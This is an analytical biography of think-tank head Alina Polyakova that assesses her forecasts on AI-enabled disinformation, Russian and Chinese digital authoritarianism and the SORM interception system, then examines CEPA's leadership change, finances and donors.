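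Her forecast about cost has proved more accurate. In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a fake American news site with Russian ties that began rewriting articles with an OpenAI model in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech tracked a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload, which used AI-generated pictures and cloned voices. They counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025.

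More content has not necessarily meant more influence. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told reporters in June 2025 that the operations his team found had not generally gained more engagement by using AI. Operators can now produce fake articles and voices for almost nothing, but they still have to find an audience.

The forecast about personalised persuasion was probably half right. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain and reported in 2025 that conversations with chatbots shifted political opinions. But tailoring the message to the individual made little difference compared with how developers had trained and prompted the model. The participants had volunteered to talk to a chatbot, whereas a Russian operation would have to reach voters who had not. There is much less public evidence of Russia using chatbots to extract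 secrets from officials.

Polyakova and Boyer also called a massive attack on Western infrastructure "inevitable". In May 2021, a criminal gang caused the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and in 2022 Russia disabled satellite modems across Europe when it invaded Ukraine. Both attacks were serious, but neither followed the pattern Polyakova and Boyer had expected, in which attackers reuse hacking tools leaked from a Western intelligence agency.

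### The Chinese and Russian models

By 2019 Polyakova was also studying how governments used technology at home. That August, she and her Brookings colleague Chris Meserole published a policy brief, *Exporting digital authoritarianism*. It defined digital authoritarianism as authoritarian governments' use of digital technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations".

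The definition covers two different activities. When a Chinese company sells cameras to Ecuador, Ecuador's government chooses to buy them and uses them on its own citizens. Russia spreads disinformation in Germany without the German government buying anything. Polyakova and Meserole call both activities exports, which makes Russia look more like a rival supplier to China than their evidence on sales supports.

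In Polyakova and Meserole's account, China put the internet under state control in 1996, when only 150,000 Chinese people were online, and then built the system of filters known as the Great Firewall. From 2005 it added a national camera network. A later programme, Sharp Eyes, aimed to cover all public spaces and connect the cameras to phones and televisions, with AI to recognise faces. They described the planned national "social credit" score, which would combine bank, hospital and online records, as more an aspiration than a reality.

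Chinese surveillance was harshest in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities held up to a million people in camps and prisons. Police checkpoints had iris scanners and access to nearby cameras. Officers collected DNA from Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and some residents had to install spyware on their phones. The authors feared that China would sell this technology abroad. They counted at least 18 countries that used Chinese surveillance systems and 36 governments that had held Chinese-led training on managing media or information. Ecuador's intelligence services received footage from 4,300 cameras, Ethiopia had used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor journalists and opposition activists, and Venezuela had hired ZTE to build a national identity card and database.

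Russia had let the internet grow fairly freely, and Facebook, Google and Twitter were still available there in 2019. Its government therefore relied less on filtering and more on broad laws, interception and pressure on companies. Laws against "extremist" or "undesirable" material made it risky to criticise the state or call for protests. Polyakova and Meserole thought this model might spread more widely in the long run, because most governments had neither China's money nor a national firewall. The Russian model's main buyers were former Soviet states.

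They recommended that the United States label governments "digital authoritarian" if they routinely carried out mass surveillance without adequate safeguards, and sanction the companies that supplied them. They also wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and sensors, a code of conduct for democracies and technology companies, and education about manipulation. The main gap is that they never defined "adequate" safeguards. Taken literally, their test could apply to some democracies.

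In October 2019, two months after the brief, the US government restricted exports to several of the Chinese firms it discusses, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition company SenseTime. Officials had been considering such restrictions for months, so the timing is not evidence that the brief influenced them.

### SORM

Russia's interception system, SORM (System of Operative-Search Measures), is the clearest example of the cheaper model. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed it to tap telephones. In the late 1990s Russia extended it to email and web browsing, and by 2015 a third version covered all telecommunications.

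Internet and telephone companies in Russia have to install SORM equipment, which copies the traffic on their networks and sends it to the Federal Security Service (FSB). In most Western countries, police give the company a warrant and the company carries out the interception. The FSB also needs a court order, but it does not have to show it to the company, which cannot see whose data the officers are collecting. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that Russia's rules on phone interception violated the right to privacy, partly because this direct access made abuse easy.

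SORM copies messages but does not block or decrypt them. This helps explain the Yarovaya amendments of 2016, which ordered companies to store users' data and give the FSB access to encrypted communications. The messaging app Telegram refused to comply, and in April 2018 the government tried to block it. When Telegram moved its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the regulator blocked at least 18 million internet addresses, disrupting banks and news sites, but the app stayed online. Polyakova and Meserole rightly saw this as a sign of how limited Moscow's control still was.

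Polyakova (2019) argued in a December *New York Times* article that SORM was well suited to export. SORMovich, a popular package from the Russian supplier MFI Soft, cost about $20,000, and a government could add it to an open internet without first building a firewall. But she also wrote that a Russian programmer had found SORM devices leaking people's phone numbers and locations, that Russia had only a small share of the market, and that falling Chinese prices would make it harder to gain more.

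Russian firms were still selling SORM equipment in Central Asia and Latin America five years later, according to *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025), a report by the security firm Recorded Future. The report adds that Moscow can probably gain access to some of these systems, a risk Polyakova had not discussed in either 2019 text. The prospect of access gives Russia a strategic reason to encourage sales that would otherwise earn it little.

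The evidence on buyers is uneven. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan have systems modelled on SORM. Polyakova and Meserole list Middle Eastern and Latin American customers of the Russian company Protei, including telecom companies in Bahrain, Iraq, Cuba and Mexico. Protei also sells ordinary telecom equipment, so some of these customers may not have bought SORM. They also name Peter-Service, a supplier best known for billing software. It has customers in Georgia, which they count among the few former Soviet republics that had not adopted the Russian model.

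### Supply or demand

The main objection to the idea of exported authoritarianism is that the buyers' own politics may explain its spread better than Chinese or Russian strategy does. A ruler who fears protests will look for ways to monitor opponents whether or not Beijing or Moscow encourages it. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss made a similar argument in 2020, noting that Chinese technology could spread without any plan to make other governments resemble China's.

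One of Polyakova's examples fits this objection. In the December article she wrote that other countries had "followed Moscow's lead" on internet shutdowns, and cited Iran, which cut off its internet during protests in November 2019. Russia's law allowing the state to isolate the country's internet had come into force only that month, and Iran had been building its own national network for years. Egypt had shut down almost its entire internet during mass protests in 2011, so governments did not need to get the idea from Russia.

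Polyakova and Meserole wrote about "aspiring" authoritarians who wanted more control, expected lower prices to increase demand, and also proposed sanctions on suppliers in Europe and Israel. Their call for a democratic alternative assumes that buyers have a choice. But nearly all their evidence concerns China and Russia, so readers learn little about why a particular government bought a system or who else offered one. Steven Feldstein, who studies technology and repression, published a broader count a month later. He found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, and many of the buyers were democracies.

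Andrzejewski, Horigoshi and colleagues (2023) studied online censorship in Azerbaijan, Nicaragua, Serbia, Turkey and Uganda for AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary. Their study, *Innovators and Emulators*, used reports by media watchdogs, democracy statistics and interviews with 18 experts. It found that some governments had copied Chinese or Russian laws almost word for word. One expert described a recent Nicaraguan law as "basically [a] copy-paste from Russia". This supports Polyakova's view that Russia's legal methods are easy for other governments to copy.

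The pattern was less clear for technology. Azerbaijan had borrowed from Chinese and Russian law, but bought equipment for inspecting internet traffic from Israeli and Canadian firms. Turkey had its own telecom industry and, according to the experts, also took ideas from the West. Nicaragua lacked the skills for advanced censorship, so its government arrested journalists instead. Huawei had helped Uganda's government break into opposition politicians' communications, the kind of direct assistance that Polyakova and Meserole had worried about.

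The researchers chose these five countries partly because China, Russia and the West were competing for influence there, so the sample cannot show how common such borrowing is worldwide. A copied law also does not prove that Russia caused the crackdown, since Nicaragua's government might otherwise have written its own. But Azerbaijan's purchases suggest that sanctions on Chinese and Russian suppliers alone would achieve little, because a determined government can buy elsewhere. The 2019 brief's proposal to include European and Israeli firms, though only a few words long, may therefore be one of its more important recommendations.

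## Appointment as president and CEO of CEPA

Polyakova became president and chief executive of the Center for European Policy Analysis in February or the first days of March 2020. She was at Brookings until February, and she used her new title in *The Global Engagement Center* (Polyakova, 2020), a statement to a Senate subcommittee dated 5 March. The statement concerned the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation, a subject she already knew.

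CEPA probably announced the appointment around the turn of the year. It wrote that Polyakova "will lead" the institute, and she spoke of taking it "into the next decade".

### An institute for Central and Eastern Europe

CEPA was then a small institute with a fairly narrow subject. Cause IQ's *Program areas at CEPA*, which draws on tax records, gives its founding year as 2007. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA)* names A. Wess Mitchell as a co-founder. Mitchell ran CEPA until 2017, when he joined the first Trump administration as assistant secretary of state for Europe.

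CEPA studied Central and Eastern Europe, where Poland, the Baltic states and others had joined NATO after the Cold War, and it tried to persuade Washington that these allies mattered beyond their own region. Mitchell and the political scientist Jakub Grygiel explained why in *The Unquiet Frontier* (2016). They argued that rivals such as Russia and China test the United States at the edges of its alliances, where a challenge is least risky. If the United States fails one exposed ally, allies elsewhere may conclude that they can't rely on it either.

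In 2015 CEPA hired Marcin Zaborowski to set up an office in Warsaw, as Post Eagle's *Marcin Zaborowski Named CEPA Executive Vice President* (2015) reported. CEPA also worked on Russian disinformation before Polyakova came. In 2016, the year the first *Trojan Horses* volume came out, Edward Lucas and Peter Pomerantsev wrote a CEPA report on Russian propaganda in the region.

Peter Doran, Mitchell's deputy, succeeded him as president and oversaw rapid growth. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Center For European Policy Analysis*, a collection of the institute's tax filings.

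| Year | President | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mitchell, then Doran | 2.28 | 2.25 | 0.30 |
| 2018 | Doran | 2.83 | 2.73 | 0.40 |
| 2019 | Doran | 3.67 | 4.06 | 0.00 |
| 2020 | Doran, then Polyakova | 4.93 | 4.47 | 0.46 |
| 2021 | Polyakova | 4.63 | 3.57 | 1.52 |
| 2022 | Polyakova | 5.70 | 4.10 | 3.12 |
| 2023 | Polyakova | 3.71 | 4.98 | 1.85 |

CEPA's revenue had nearly tripled between 2014 and 2019, but in 2019 its spending grew faster than its revenue. It ended that year with a loss of $393,581 and net assets of $4,467, enough for about ten hours of spending. Polyakova inherited these finances a few weeks before the pandemic closed most offices in Washington.

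The 2020 figures also overstate the size of the organisation she ran. The two highest-paid people that year, at $250,000 each, were Mitchell, who had returned as vice chairman, and Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official. The filing lists Colby as a senior fellow of the Marathon Initiative, a separate think tank that the two men had founded in 2019, so CEPA was probably housing the new organisation while it got started. Neither man drew a salary from CEPA in 2021, and its wage bill fell from $2.3 million to $1.4 million.

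### The board's reasons

The chairman, Larry Hirsch, praised Polyakova's success in "designing, building, and growing two innovative initiatives from scratch". He didn't name them, but he almost certainly meant the Atlantic Council's work on disinformation and Russia and the Brookings project on democracy and emerging technology. The same announcement credits her with developing the first and founding the second.

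Hirsch's description suits Polyakova's work at the Atlantic Council, where the *Trojan Horses* reports had grown from one volume into a series, better than her work at Brookings. She had probably been a project director at Brookings for less than a year, so she had little time to grow anything she may well have designed and built there.

Mitchell gave a different reason, her "understanding of emerging trends in technology and geopolitics". This must refer mainly to the Brookings papers on AI and political warfare and to the 2019 brief on digital authoritarianism. He wanted her to continue CEPA's work on America's eastern allies in ways "adapted to the new strategic environment". So the board seems to have hired her to add technology to CEPA's existing focus on Central and Eastern Europe. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned her research on the radical right, although her book appears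 in the biography at the end.

This account comes from the institute itself, and the people quoted had every reason to sound enthusiastic. Doran said that he was "immensely proud" of CEPA's record and that Polyakova would advance its mission, but neither he nor the board explained why he was leaving. The announcement also doesn't mention the 2019 loss. CEPA had almost no reserves, so the board had an obvious interest in someone who could attract money for new projects, which may be part of what Hirsch meant by building and growing.

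### From fellow to chief executive

A think tank fellow mainly does research, often with money that someone else has raised. David Rubenstein's gift had paid for Polyakova's first two years at Brookings. At CEPA she had to raise money for other people's research as well as her own. CEPA's tax filings list her as president and board treasurer, and the treasurer's position gave her a formal role in overseeing the accounts.

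She also had to choose the staff. Geysha González, a former deputy director of the Atlantic Council's Eurasia Center, joined in 2020 and was senior vice president by 2021. The senior staff changed quickly, according to filings that list CEPA's officers and best-paid employees. Of the eight people on the 2019 list who drew a salary, only Ben Hodges, a retired general who had commanded the US Army in Europe, still did by 2021. By 2023 he was no longer on the list, which then included Samuel Greene, a scholar of Russian politics, as head of the programme on democratic resilience.

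The financial results are good but uneven. CEPA made a surplus in each of Polyakova's first three years, then lost almost $1.3 million in 2023. The loss may look worse than it was, because American charities usually record a multi-year pledge as income when the donor makes it, so some of the money CEPA spent in 2023 could have appeared in its 2022 revenue. Kindora's *Center for European Policy Analysis* lists revenue and spending of $5.1 million each for 2024. Revenue was 39 percent higher than in 2019, or roughly 13 percent higher after inflation. CEPA had grown much faster under Mitchell and Doran, though from a smaller base and without building up reserves.

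### New programmes and a new biography

Under Polyakova, CEPA set up a Digital Innovation Initiative, which CEPA describes in its tax filings as advocating "transatlantic unity on digital regulation". By November 2026 CEPA listed a Tech Policy Program, apparently the successor to this initiative, and a Defense Tech Initiative. It also had a Global Shadow War Initiative and two programmes on defence and on democratic resilience. Its front page that month still carried articles about Czech public broadcasting and a Russian plot against Poland, alongside articles on the newer subject of technology, including American chip controls and Nvidia.

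CEPA now has European offices in Brussels and London and no longer lists Warsaw among its locations. Brussels suits an institute that wants to influence technology policy, because the EU writes its digital rules there.

Polyakova continued to testify before Congress, appearing before the Senate in June 2025 ahead of the NATO summit in The Hague, where the allies agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. She is also the Donald Marron Senior Fellow at the Kissinger Center of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), where she was previously an adjunct professor. An earlier CNAS biography, *Dr. Alina Polyakova*, lists her as a board member of the Free Russia Foundation and the Institute of Modern Russia, two American organisations that oppose Putin's government.

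She was still president and CEO in 2026, but CEPA had rewritten her biography. The 2020 version described her as an expert on transatlantic issues who wrote about Russian political warfare, European security, digital authoritarianism and the effect of new technologies on democracies. It didn't mention AI by name. The 2026 version starts with her record as a chief executive and lists "AI and tech policy, defense innovation, and strategic competition with China and Russia" as CEPA's main concerns. It no longer mentions her book, her sociology degrees or "digital authoritarianism".

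Some of this reflects a change of audience. The first biography had to explain why a researcher should run an institute, whereas the second presents her as an adviser to company boards and officials. CEPA still works on the older subjects. In June 2026 it received a three-year grant to build a coalition of European civic groups against Russian disinformation and illicit finance, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Center for European Policy Analysis* (2026). The project is similar to Polyakova's 2016 recommendation that the EU pay for watchdog organisations.

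Both biographies overstate the length of her experience. The first describes "over a decade" of leadership, but ten years earlier she was a graduate student doing fieldwork among Svoboda's activists. It also lists her as a former professor at Bern, where she had been a researcher. The second, from six years later, describes "over 20 years of leadership experience across policy institutions". About eleven years would be more accurate, counting from her move to the Atlantic Council.

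### Who pays for CEPA

In *Our Supporters*, CEPA thanks "individuals, corporations, foundations, and governments" for their funding. The easiest donor to trace is its chairman's family foundation. The Hirsch Family Foundation gave CEPA more than $5.2 million between 2010 and 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and advocacy groups. Judging by CEPA's filings, that was probably a little over 40 percent of its income in those years. Laurence Hirsch, the chairman who publicly explained Polyakova's appointment, was also a director of the foundation that had done the most to fund CEPA.

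CEPA has become less dependent on him. The Hirsch Family Foundation's 2020 tax return, *Return of Private Foundation*, lists two payments of $325,000 to CEPA, or 13 percent of CEPA's revenue that year. Much of the change probably came before Polyakova became president, since CEPA's income had already grown quickly.

Grantable's *Center for European Policy Analysis* records $9.4 million in grants between 2020 and 2024 but seems to count several Hirsch payments twice. Without the repeats, the total is about $8 million. The donors differ in political outlook. The conservative Sarah Scaife Foundation gave about $427,000, and George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society gave $350,000. The National Endowment for Democracy, which gets most of its money from Congress, gave almost $500,000.

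These grants make up only about a third of CEPA's revenue over the five years. The rest came from companies, governments, individuals and any foundations the database missed. Media Bias/Fact Check names Google, Amazon Web Services, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems among the donors. *Google Promotes Internet Censorship in Europe*, an article on the conservative opinion site Liberty Nation, cites CEPA's list of supporters for 2025, which includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It adds that Apple, Google and Lockheed Martin sponsored CEPA's 2024 forum.

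Several of these companies have a direct interest in what CEPA studies. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems sell weapons to NATO governments, and the technology companies face EU rules on competition, privacy and online content. CEPA describes helping "transatlantic businesses navigate changing strategic landscapes" as part of its work. It also offers corporate memberships, so the same company can be a donor, a member and a subject of CEPA's research.

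Liberty Nation accuses the technology companies of funding an institute that supports censorship, because a CEPA researcher, Anda Bologa, had defended the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires large platforms to reduce the risks from illegal content and disinformation, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Bologa's defense of a law that regulates Google and Meta, both CEPA donors, is some evidence that donors don't dictate what CEPA publishes.

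But one article can't settle the matter. Donors may care more about which subjects an institute takes up, or about meeting officials at its events, than about its conclusions. "Transatlantic unity on digital regulation" could also suit American technology companies if it meant European rules moving closer to American ones.

The more common criticism is of think tanks in general. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* describes research on policy institutes with about €350 million in funding, at least €115 million of it from American sources. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for fairer lobbying, worries that EU officials treat the institutes as independent experts although some depend on companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

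Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) counted over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors going to leading Washington foreign policy think tanks in 2024. About 40 percent of the institutes disclosed no donors. Quincy, itself a think tank, favours a more restrained foreign policy than CEPA. It suggested that such funding might explain why so many institutes backed the American attack on Iran in February 2026, but these totals don't rule out that donors choose institutes that already agree with them.

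According to the Quincy Institute's *Quincy Brief*, think tank witnesses don't commonly disclose possible funding conflicts when they testify to Congress, a point that applies to anyone in Polyakova's position. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose certain government funding but not corporate donations, and the Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

CEPA states alongside its articles that it maintains "a strict intellectual independence policy" across its projects and publications. To judge how well the policy works, readers would need to know how much each company gave CEPA and what the money paid for. Polyakova had asked European parties and civic groups for similar openness in 2016.
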